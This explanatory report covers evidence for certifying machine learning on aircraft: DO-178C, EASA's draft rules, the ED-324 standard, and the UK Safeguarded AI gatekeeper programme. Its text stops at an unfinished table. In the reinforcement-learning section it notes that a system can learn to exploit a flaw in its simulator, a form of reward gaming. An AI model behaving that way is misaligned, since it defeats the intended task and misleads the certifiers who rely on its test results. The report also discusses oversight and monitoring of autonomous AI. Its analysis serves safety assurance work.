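# Provable and Trustable AI in Aviation: What Can Support an Airworthiness Claim

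## What an airworthiness assessment asks, and what "provable" and "trustable" AI mean

Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness for safe flight. An aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), decides whether an aircraft is airworthy by comparing the manufacturer's evidence with published requirements. For software, that evidence has always relied on people having written the program and being able to explain why each part was there. Machine learning removes this basis because engineers choose only the program's general form, and a training procedure then sets its numbers from examples. The result is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that can have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For use on aircraft, engineers mostly plan to freeze the weights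 before flight so that the network does not keep learning in the air.

Researchers are studying such functions for many uses, mostly of modest criticality. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviewed 70 articles on AI in aerospace. Flight management and operation, which includes trajectory prediction and autonomous landing, made up 39% of the applications, and predictive maintenance made up 34%. Only three applications fell into the second most severe class of failure, and commercial aircraft at the time carried no AI components.

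Researchers have tried to close that gap in two ways. Some try to prove mathematically that a system behaves safely, an approach loosely called provable AI. Others gather evidence about a system's data, training, testing and design that would justify relying on it, which is the idea behind trustable AI. How useful either approach is to an authority depends on what the authority needs.

### How an authority reaches a finding

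For large aeroplanes, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, whose current text dates from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule requires equipment to perform its intended function throughout the aircraft's operating envelope, including in turbulence and lightning. It also requires that the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer that failure must be. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one means of compliance, which is a method the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met. Applicants may propose other methods, so the rule does not exclude neural networks, but they have lacked an agreed means of compliance.

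The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. The applicant lists the system's functions, how each could fail, and how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on it. Each failure, with its effects, is called a failure condition. Luettig and colleagues did this for ADIMA, a small system that identifies the device wired to an aircraft computer by measuring how voltage varies with current. The test devices are LEDs for cabin or emergency lighting. Getting an LED's colour wrong has no effect on safety. Reporting a healthy LED as broken is minor, because it leads to early maintenance. Reporting a broken LED as healthy is major, because a light recorded as working is out. Mistaking another device for an LED and driving current through it is catastrophic, because it may cause a fire.

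These wrong answers all come from one recognition function, and they span the scale. An assessor therefore learns rather little from the function's overall accuracy, and needs to know which confusions occur and what each one leads to.

The scale for large aeroplanes has five steps. The development assurance level (DAL) in the table grades the rigour of development, and the last column gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

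| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
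| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight, which is too long for any test campaign to observe. The figure rests partly on guesswork. In the 1960s the British regulators of Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Then they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA still treats the number as an aid to judgement. An applicant who meets it has not shown compliance if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

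In addition to the numerical requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and its guidance has applicants look for shared design errors as well as shared hardware. Running two copies of the same neural network side by side protects against a broken processor but not against a flaw in the training, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same input.

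The circular also separates failures, which happen to parts that used to work, from errors, which are mistakes in the requirements, design or implementation and are there from the start. Probabilities suit failures because engineers can measure how often parts break. They are poorly suited to errors, since a programming mistake produces the same wrong output for the same input every time, on every aircraft of the type. EASA has explained that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process.

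Development assurance provides that confidence. The applicant takes planned steps to find and correct errors, and the steps are more demanding when the consequences of an error are worse. Simple systems can do without development assurance because engineers can test them exhaustively, but complex systems have too many states for that. ARP4754, the guide to developing aircraft systems, defines the levels A to E, and the FAA (2011) has applicants propose a level for each function and each item and justify it in their certification plan. If two independent items would both have to go wrong to cause a failure, the guide allows a lower level for one or both, so a system's architecture can reduce the assurance a component needs.

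A trained network's mistakes can be expressed as a rate, as failures can, but they are errors in the circular's sense. If a frozen network misreads 1% of its test images, nothing has broken, and it will misread those same images every time. The 1% therefore shouldn't be entered in the safety calculation as a failure rate. It is also a rate per image rather than per flight hour, and the mistakes may well cluster, for example during a single approach in fog.

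### What DO-178C requires of software

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the equivalent document as ED-12C. Compliance with the previous edition had been the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades before that, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*. The standard lists objectives the applicant must show it has met, for instance that the source code complies with the low-level requirements from which programmers wrote it. Level A has 71 objectives, 30 of which someone other than the developer must verify, and level D has 26.

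Two of the ideas behind these objectives matter most for machine learning.

One is requirements tracing. The applicant breaks each system requirement down into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements, then code, and records every link. The record must show both that the program implements every requirement and that every piece of code traces back to one. Code that doesn't trace back to a requirement could cause unintended behaviour.

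The other is structural coverage. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code they exercise. At level C the tests must reach every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the spoilers when the wheels are on the ground *and* the lever is armed, three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. If some code stays untouched after all the requirements-based tests have run, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code is unintended and should not be there.

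At level D, the objectives cover only the high-level requirements. The applicant must test the finished program against them, but does not have to show structural coverage or trace the requirements down to the source code. Level C requires both, so for neural networks the step from D to C is much larger than it appears.

DO-178C does not spell out why meeting its objectives should make software safe. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* began to develop the missing argument by examining the assumptions behind the guidance and its claims about test coverage. A NASA project for the FAA later wrote out an assurance case for the standard, a structured argument with its evidence. This argument matters in practice when a technology cannot meet an objective. For example, nobody can propose a substitute for structural coverage without knowing what structural coverage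 was for.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The applicant must state and justify every assumption. If the proof concerns source code, the applicant must also show that the property survives compilation into the program that runs. Some testing on the target computer is always required. The FAA recognises DO-178C's supplements along with the standard, and has accepted proof for conventional code under these conditions for well over a decade.

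### Where trained networks break the scheme

A typical layer of a neural network computes h = max(0, Wx + b). Here x is the layer's input, W and b hold its weights, and h is the output, which feeds the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to make the average penalty over N examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and L is the penalty for the difference between them. No requirement appears in this formula. Requirements enter only indirectly, through somebody's choice of examples and of penalty.

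The first difficulty is tracing the network's behaviour to requirements. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies W by x to a requirement to compute that product. But the weights determine the network's behaviour, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these numbers, so no engineer can name the requirement that an individual weight serves.

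Structural coverage, which is meant to expose unintended behaviour, works even less well for neural networks. Every input passes through every layer and so exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can yield 100% coverage. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a working network from one with random weights, because replacing the weights leaves the code unchanged and one test would still cover it.

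Both problems stem from the difficulty of specification. People use machine learning for tasks they cannot write rules for. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, give pedestrian detection as an example and ask how far a dataset might contribute to the specification. If the dataset is the whole specification, nobody can call the data wrong, because there is nothing to compare them with. The specification therefore needs a statement of what the function must do that is independent of the dataset, if only at the system level.

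Two more difficulties arise after training. A network may do well on its test data but badly on a case unlike any in that data, and such cases are hard to find in advance. Engineers also train networks on powerful machines, using software that may not suit a safety-critical computer. Moving the trained network to less powerful avionics hardware can introduce small numerical differences.

### The statement of concerns of 2021

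The industry compiled a shared list of these concerns early on. In June 2019 EUROCAE set up a working group, WG-114, which joined with SAE International's committee G-34. By early 2021 the joint group had more than 500 members, including regulators, manufacturers and airlines. Its first major product was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), which EUROCAE published as ER-022. It reviews the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems and assesses whether they fit a typical machine-learning development. EUROCAE's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), states that the purpose is to understand how and why the existing standards cannot be relied on for machine learning.

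Bezzecchi and colleagues condense the document into six concerns:

- Existing development assurance does not address specifications made of data, or the uncertainty that comes with probabilistic design.
- Development from data upsets the capture of requirements, their tracing and the explicit description of a design.
- Gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour.
- Conventional verification is poor at predicting and detecting such behaviour.
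- Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does.
- Conventional systems around the network must cope with outputs whose quality engineers can state only as a probability.

The group has since drafted a standard for machine-learning development, which it first hoped to issue in 2022 and later rescheduled for mid-2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first issue covers only levels C and D, and that the members had not reached agreement on A and B. The draft therefore begins to address the concern about development assurance for the lower levels, but not for the higher ones.

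Because a weight cannot be traced to a requirement, regulators' new draft rules mostly replace that kind of tracing with a documented path from the raw data through each training run to the final model. This helps an investigator find where a fault came from, but it does not show that every part of the program is there for a reason, as the upward trace in DO-178C did.

The concerns about training data and unintended behaviour are further from being resolved. There are now agreed terms for what data should be (complete, correct and representative), but there is no accepted way to show that a given dataset is sufficient, and nothing has replaced structural coverage. In late 2024, Luettig and colleagues published a list of unsolved problems that was nearly the same as the 2021 list. It included validating intent, showing that verification is sufficient, generalising to new inputs, measuring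 uncertainty and controlling unintended behaviour.

Explainability is a partly solved problem. Gabreau and colleagues observed that neural networks work by correlation while explanations need causes, and that someone would then have to prove the explanation correct. Both difficulties remain. In its guidance, EASA accepts that fully understanding a model may not be possible, and expects extra safety measures where it isn't. That may be enough for an advisory system that a pilot can overrule, but it seems less likely to be enough for a function that acts alone.

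The last concern, integration, is partly procedural, and the draft standard adds a check that the installed model performs as well as the trained one. There is still no settled way to include a probabilistic output in a safety assessment designed for component failures.

### Two labels without a standard definition

Provable AI is best understood as AI that has been mathematically proved to have a stated property, relative to a specification and assumptions. In symbols, the proof shows that the property φ(x, f(x)) holds for every input x in some set X. For example, a single neuron might compute max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Because 2x₁ − x₂ cannot exceed 2, neither can the output. This proof covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs, while tests would cover only the inputs somebody tried. The proof does not cover an input of 1.5, which is outside the assumed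 range, or show that an output of 2 is safe.

Trustable AI is AI that a body of evidence on data, training, testing, design and oversight justifies relying on. Most writers call it "trustworthy" or "trusted". EASA uses the term "AI trustworthiness" for a concept that is broader than safety and divides it into blocks. Bezzecchi and colleagues list three blocks (AI assurance, human factors, and the mitigation of safety risks). *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) includes a trustworthiness analysis, with its ethical assessment, as a fourth.

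Neither "provable" nor "trustable" has a standard definition, and meeting either description is not enough to obtain a certificate. The two also overlap. A proof is one fairly strong item in a body of evidence, and its assumptions need support from evidence other than proof. An authority therefore does not have to choose between provable and trustable AI.

### Four claims that are easily run together

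When somebody says that an AI system is "proved safe" or "shown to be trustworthy", the statement usually bundles four claims:

1. The model satisfies a property.
2. The property captures safety.
3. The deployed code equals the model.
4. The world matches the assumptions.

ADIMA can illustrate how much they differ. Suppose someone proved that, with its trained networks, the system rejects every device whose curve of voltage against current differs from all the reference curves by more than a set margin. This would establish that the model satisfies a property, and it would be a respectable result because it would cover every such curve, not just the ones in the test set.

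The theorem does not establish that the property captures safety. The hazard was a fire from driving current through the wrong device. A device that is not an LED but has an LED's curve would pass, and could start a fire even though the theorem holds. Finding this gap takes an engineer who knows what people might plug in, because no further computation on the network can expose it.

The theorem applies to the model, not directly to the deployed code. The proof may treat the weights as exact real numbers, whereas the aircraft computer rounds them, perhaps to only a few bits. If the installed function g can differ from the model f by up to ε, the property carries over to g only if it holds for f with enough margin that a change of ε cannot violate it. Someone has to establish ε and show that the compiler and processor keep the difference within it.

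The proof also assumes that ADIMA's reference curves describe the devices in service. Those curves came from laboratory measurements, but LEDs in an aircraft age, heat up and are connected by long cables. If their curves drift, the assumption fails even though the proof is still correct, and the system may reject devices it should accept. In emergency lighting this can lead to a failure condition, because the system will not light any LEDs if it recognises none.

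None of the four claims is unique to AI. Under DO-333, applicants already justify their assumptions and show that a property still holds after compilation. Under ARP4754, they validate the requirements, which is how conventional engineering checks that the property captures safety. Separating such claims is not new either. Luettig and colleagues apply a NASA and FAA framework, the Overarching Properties, which has three properties. One, Intent, means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete for what people want, which is close to the claim that the property captures safety. Another, Correctness, means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions, so it covers the other three claims. For neural networks, it is useful to keep those three separate because different people establish them with different tools.

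The remaining overarching property, innocuity, has no counterpart among the four. It requires that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not need must do no unacceptable harm. One can identify such a part in conventional code but not in a neural network, because the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour. The nearest substitute is to keep adding properties until they cover every dangerous behaviour, but the argument then depends again on the claim that the property captures safety.

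Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for weak evidence for another. A proof over all inputs in X does not show how often the aircraft will meet inputs outside X. A million images from real flights help estimate that frequency, but can still miss a failure-causing input that a proof would have found. An authority needs all four claims, each supported to the confidence that the failure condition requires. Anyone assessing a programme's results can check which of the four its evidence supports.

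## The draft European rules and the joint machine-learning standard for aviation

As of December 2026, Europe has only draft rules on machine learning aboard aircraft. EASA is writing objectives that an applicant would have to meet. The joint EUROCAE and SAE group that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns is writing a standard for developing machine-learning systems, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the authorities accept it as a means of compliance, applicants will be able to use it for machine learning as they use DO-178C for ordinary software.

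EASA has published its objectives in a series of concept papers: Issue 01 in December 2021, Issue 02 in March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026. The papers are not binding, and EASA warned in Issue 02 that the guidance does not guarantee approval. They still have practical force because EASA can write their objectives into a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a novel question for a single project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already handled the first applications from several manufacturers and suppliers this way. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's projects include an AI-based traffic detector, which Guillaume Soudain, the agency's AI programme manager, thought might be certified early in 2026.

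The concept papers feed into NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. The notice contains draft regulatory text, which EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act.

### How much authority the AI has

EASA classifies AI systems by how much people delegate to them. The levels in the table are those EASA (2026) presented to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors. The finer divisions come from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog guide to the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03.

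| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1A | Human augmentation | The AI sharpens what a person perceives, and the person decides |
| 1B | Decision assistance | The AI helps a person choose, and the person decides |
| 2A | Cooperation | The AI acts automatically towards the user's goal, and the user can override it |
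| 2B | Collaboration | The AI and the user work towards a shared goal, and the user can override it |
| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded | The AI decides and acts, and a person at a distance can step in when alerted |
| 3B | Advanced automation, unsupervised | The AI decides and acts with no human involvement |

A system with a low AI level can still be dangerous. An AI-enhanced weather radar belongs to Level 1A, yet a wrong picture could lead a crew into a thunderstorm. The failure condition therefore has to be assessed separately from the level. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA explains that it adjusts the assurance requirements to both the safety impact and the AI's authority.

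In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Taken literally, that position would exclude Level 2. EASA relies on human oversight instead, though it concedes that having a human in the loop is not enough. The person also needs training, timely alerts and a working override.

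### Development in the shape of a W

Learning assurance is EASA's counterpart to development assurance for systems that learn from data. It consists of planned actions to show that developers found and corrected the errors in a data-driven process, and that the resulting system meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbances.

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up the other, verifying each level against the requirements they wrote on the way down. Machine learning adds another V, making a W. In ED-324, the added V covers defining, training and verifying the model. The conventional V then covers implementing the model and integrating it into the aircraft's systems.

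The applicant starts at the system level with the usual functional hazard assessment. EASA's objectives then require a list of everyone who will use the system, a concept of operations, and a breakdown of the system's functions to the lowest level. The applicant assigns the functions that use machine learning to a machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the processing of their inputs and outputs. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, shows that a constituent can contain several items of hardware and software or be one part of a single item. In both cases, engineers treat the constituent as one entity for assurance, which gives them a boundary around everything that conventional standards do not fit.

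Next the applicant states the conditions under which the system is meant to work. In EASA's terms, the operational domain describes these conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes them in finer detail for the machine-learning constituent. (Carmakers use "ODD" for the system-level description.) For ADIMA, the device recogniser described earlier, the operational domain might cover cabin temperature, cable length and the age of the LEDs. The ODD would add the voltages, currents and measurement noise that those conditions produce at the network's input.

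Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA requires these descriptions but gives developers no method for writing them. They propose a tabular language that records each parameter's range and distribution and traces it back to the operational domain. Using it on a collision-avoidance system, they produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work had for the same use. Their method covers only some of EASA's objectives, but it shows that developers can turn an abstract requirement into a document an authority could inspect.

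According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 treats the two domains as a proxy for tracing behaviour to requirements. This proxy is much weaker than tracing itself, because it can show that an output occurred under conditions the network was built for, but not that anybody wanted that output.

The next step is data management, in which the applicant sets requirements for the data's completeness, accuracy and labelling, verifies the data against them, and keeps separate sets for training, validation and testing. EASA also expects the data to represent the conditions of operation. Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one flight in a thousand meets a certain kind of fog, a representative set of 10,000 flights contains about ten examples of it, which may be too few to learn from or to test on. Completeness is also hard to reach just by collecting more data. If engineers divide each of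 ten ODD parameters into five ranges, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. A million images would leave most of them empty, so someone has to argue which combinations matter.

The applicant then describes the model's architecture and identifies the hardware and software used to train it. If the applicant wants credit for the training process, those tools must be qualified, which means showing that they can be trusted for the purpose. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the tools as little as possible and to concentrate the evidence on the frozen model. Its early guidance and the first issue of ED-324 cover only supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples with known answers, and only when that learning takes place before flight.

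After verification, described below, engineers implement the model on the aircraft's computer. DO-178C still applies to the software and DO-254 to the electronic hardware, but neither is enough to show that the installed model behaves like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can assess this only once the model runs in its system or software context, because no single item contains the whole behaviour. EASA's objective LM-06 therefore requires the applicant to document every transformation between training and flight and show that it does not degrade the model. A later change of processor requires a new impact analysis. The W-shaped process ends like the V-shaped one, with verification of the complete system against the original requirements.

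### What the evidence must show about the model

In ED-324, validation checks that the requirements are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose, while verification checks that the datasets and the trained model meet them. The distinction matters as much for machine learning as for ordinary software, because a network can pass verification against a poor requirement.

For performance, the applicant chooses suitable measures and tests the model on independent data that reflect the conditions of operation. EASA's objective LM-04 goes further and calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. The simplest such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a fixed model makes errors on a fraction ê of n independent test examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate e satisfies

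e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If a model makes errors on 1% of 10,000 test examples, its true error rate is at most about 2.2%, with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin of 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million examples. The bound also assumes that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test examples, so its reliability depends on how strong the evidence is that the test data are representative. Applicants can combine such calculations with broader testing and with theoretical measures of the model's complexity. MLEAP, a project in the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, investigated practical ways to establish such bounds.

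Robustness has two parts. The first is resistance to small disturbances of the input, such as sensor noise. For a test input x, the output f(x′) should stay within a stated tolerance of f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x. The second is acceptable behaviour in adverse or abnormal situations, which are harder to describe in a formula. For example, a network that tolerates pixel noise can still misread a wet surface.

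EASA separates explainability by audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how the model works well enough to justify and debug it. Pilots and controllers need relevant information at the right time and level of detail. Possible evidence includes inherently simpler architectures, rules extracted from the network, and heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output. The European Cockpit Association sets a stricter standard. It considers black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their processing. Most deep networks would not meet this standard, but EASA could accept them with extra safety measures.

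Monitoring in service completes the evidence. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Even a network with frozen weights needs monitoring, because sensors age, airlines open new routes and the inputs drift away from the data that supported approval. If the developer retrains the model, the new version has to go through a controlled change process. Monitoring cannot make up for thin evidence before approval, because the first sign of a rare dangerous error may be an accident.

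### Where proof comes in

Formal methods are used in this scheme mainly for model verification. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring the formal analysis of neural networks as an acceptable means of compliance, together with run-time monitors and automatically generated test data. Robustness guarantees may also support the generalisation evidence for LM-04. Once the network is implemented as software, DO-333 covers proofs about the code, because ED-324 leaves DO-178C and its supplements in place.

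Proof is therefore optional in EASA's framework, which relies mostly on other evidence. Proposed Issue 03 explains that developers cannot exhaustively verify a learning system's behaviour, mefby reports, so EASA aims to bound and manage the uncertainty. In the terms used earlier, this is a framework for trustable AI that can include provable parts.

How large those parts can be depends a good deal on the ODD. Engineers must define the set X of inputs that a proof covers. If a network takes in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, the ODD's ranges define X almost directly. If it takes in camera images, the ODD might specify daylight and at least five kilometres' visibility, which nobody can translate into an exact set of pixel values. Engineers can still prove robustness in small neighbourhoods around individual images, but these do not together cover the ODD.

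The W-shaped process also treats separately the four claims that the phrase "proved safe" tends to combine. Formal verification can support the claim that the model satisfies a property, and validation of the requirements supports the claim that the property captures safety. The evidence for LM-06 supports the claim that the deployed code equals the model. The data work and in-service monitoring support the claim that the world matches the assumptions. A successful proof would reduce an applicant's testing in one step of the W, but most of the other work would remain.

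AI may also do some of the verification. EASA told the Asia-Pacific directors that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. A mathematical proof suits that condition well because a small conventional program can check it, so no one has to trust the AI that found it. The NPA may be stricter. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of the draft by the drone website 120magl, lists AI verification tools without independent human checks among the draft's exclusions.

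### Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3

Issue 02 and the NPA cover Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations with nobody present.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, usually in a simulator. There is no fixed set of examples with right answers, so much of the data management described above does not apply. Proposed Issue 03 extends the ideas of correctness, completeness and representativeness to the training scenarios. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on the simulator being accurate. A system can learn to exploit a flaw in the simulation, and even a complete list of scenarios would not reveal this if every scenario ran on the same flawed simulator.

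Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit base of knowledge and logic. In Issue 02, EASA had already noticed that some applicants were returning to such methods because of aviation's safety standards. Reviewers can read an entry in a knowledge base, unlike a learned weight. EASA still distinguishes these systems from conventional rule-based programs because an inference engine combines the entries in ways nobody wrote out. Proposed Issue 03 therefore adds a counterpart to learning assurance for symbolic systems. It also covers hybrids of symbolic AI and machine learning, and cautiously provides for large language models, with strict limits on criticality.

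The difficulty at Level 3 is providing the oversight that the AI Act requires. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 offers two forms. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. This works only if the system can detect its own problems, and a network that produces a wrong output with high confidence may raise no alert. With delegated oversight, a separate technical system replaces the human monitor. The applicant must then justify relying on that system as well, although it may be simple enough for conventional assurance.

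### The ceiling on criticality

In 2025, both texts excluded machine learning from the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it would initially accept no machine-learning constituents with items at IDAL A or B, the levels associated with catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. An applicant also could not claim a lower level merely because the network was a small part of a larger system. The group writing ED-324 set the same limit for its first issue. SAE International and EUROCAE state that developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment results in a level above C. This appears to exclude ADIMA, since one of its confusions may start a fire, unless its designers used an independent item to prevent the fire.

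The highest assurance level ED-324 covers does not appear to have changed. The draft presented in August 2025 kept the limit at level C, and the group's list of planned documents for 2026 and 2027 includes nothing on levels A and B.

EASA's limit may have moved up one level. According to 120magl, the NPA excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and provides assurance levels AL2 to AL6 for the rest. In slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, AL3 is equivalent to level C. If the NPA uses the same scale, AL2 is above ED-324's ceiling and corresponds roughly to level B. This interpretation relies on a secondary summary of a draft, and EASA has told Halldale only that it would initially limit criticality. But if it is right, the European rules would allow some hazardous functions for which the industry has no agreed development standard.

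Certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents it might prevent. Proposed Issue 03 would introduce the idea of net safety benefit. According to mefby, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its required assurance level lowered by one step. The reduction would never be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and an EASA board would judge each case.

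The idea has some merit, because a collision warning that is right 99% of the time may be much better than none. But lowering a function from B to C would also bring it under ED-324's ceiling without adding any knowledge about the network. The safety benefit would also need solid evidence, perhaps from the "shadow operations" described in Proposed Issue 03, in which a system gathers experience from real operations before anyone relies on it.

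### The FAA's objection

The FAA takes part in the group writing ED-324, but it thinks the draft emphasises the development process too much and the evaluation of the deployed system too little. The FAA would have applicants write requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

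Training usually involves random choices, so two runs with the same data and the same procedure can yield different networks. The process records would look the same for both, even if one network had a dangerous flaw. Only examining the networks themselves could reveal the difference. Process evidence is more informative under DO-178C because people write the code for reasons they can record, and reviewers can compare those reasons with the code.

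SAE International and EUROCAE defend the process view as cautious. The hazard assessment comes first, the ceiling limits the harm, a ban on learning in flight keeps the model fixed, and the objectives get stricter as the consequences get worse. They add that the standard fills a gap while leaving existing standards in place. This is a reasonable case for safe introduction, but it does not quite answer the FAA, because all of these safeguards could be applied to a network that nobody had examined closely.

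A stronger defence is that evaluations of the artefact depend on the process. If test images have leaked into the training set, the network will score well on them, and an assessor cannot tell why from the score alone without a record of where the data came from. The generalisation bound given above also assumes independent test data, and that independence depends on how people collected and separated the data.

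The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since ED-324 includes verification of the trained model and its backers call their approach performance-based. They describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at accepted thresholds. "Correct" then means good enough on a chosen measure, so the FAA has reason to press for that measure to be stated and tested on the installed system. Formal verification fits the FAA's position because a proof concerns the network itself, regardless of how its developers produced it.

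### Progress by the end of 2026

ED-324 is late. In August 2025 the group was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, planned another ballot for March 2026, and hoped to publish in June. By June, publication had slipped to the end of the year, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE does not expect to issue the supporting information, the use cases or a report on reinforcement learning until June 2027, so early users may have to apply the standard for six months without its worked examples.

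The delay also affects EASA's rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would arrive in time to support the rulemaking that the AI Act requires. EASA would also recognise the standard only if it kept covering both aircraft and air traffic management, retained its full technical scope, and reflected practice across a wide range of industry projects.

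The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that EASA has to work these requirements into its own rules.

*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this work, sets out four tasks. EASA first writes a general framework, then generic means of compliance and guidance. Next it adapts the rules for the domains that Article 108 names, and finally those for other areas such as aerodromes. The regulations to amend include the one on initial airworthiness, under which EASA certifies aircraft designs.

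NPA 2025-07 supplies the general framework. The consultation on it was due to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It eventually closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 were due by 12 August, and on 5 December EASA still labelled it "Proposed".

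EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to link the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain, but had not published it by September. This delay matters more for aircraft than the delay to the first NPA, because the airworthiness regulations would not refer to NPA 2025-07 even if EASA adopted it. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows the current phase of guidance and rulemaking running until 2027. Until EASA has consulted on the second proposal and adopted it, applicants will have to agree their evidence with EASA one project at a time.

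## The Safeguarded AI programme and proof relative to a model of the world

EASA's draft rules make proof optional, but the founders of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme wanted to make it a condition for deploying powerful AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, started the £59 million programme in 2024, and it is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to check what other AI systems were about to do. ARIA hoped to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

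Aviation's safety figures are guarantees only in a loose sense, because they rest on measured failure rates and confidence in the development process. A proof that an AI function keeps an aircraft safe would be stronger evidence than authorities usually get for conventional equipment. But it would be about a mathematical model of the aircraft's surroundings, and critics of the programme doubt the value of such a proof.

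### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The plan follows the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published with sixteen co-authors. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from the components in the table, and they grade each component on a scale of strength.

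| Component | What it does | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
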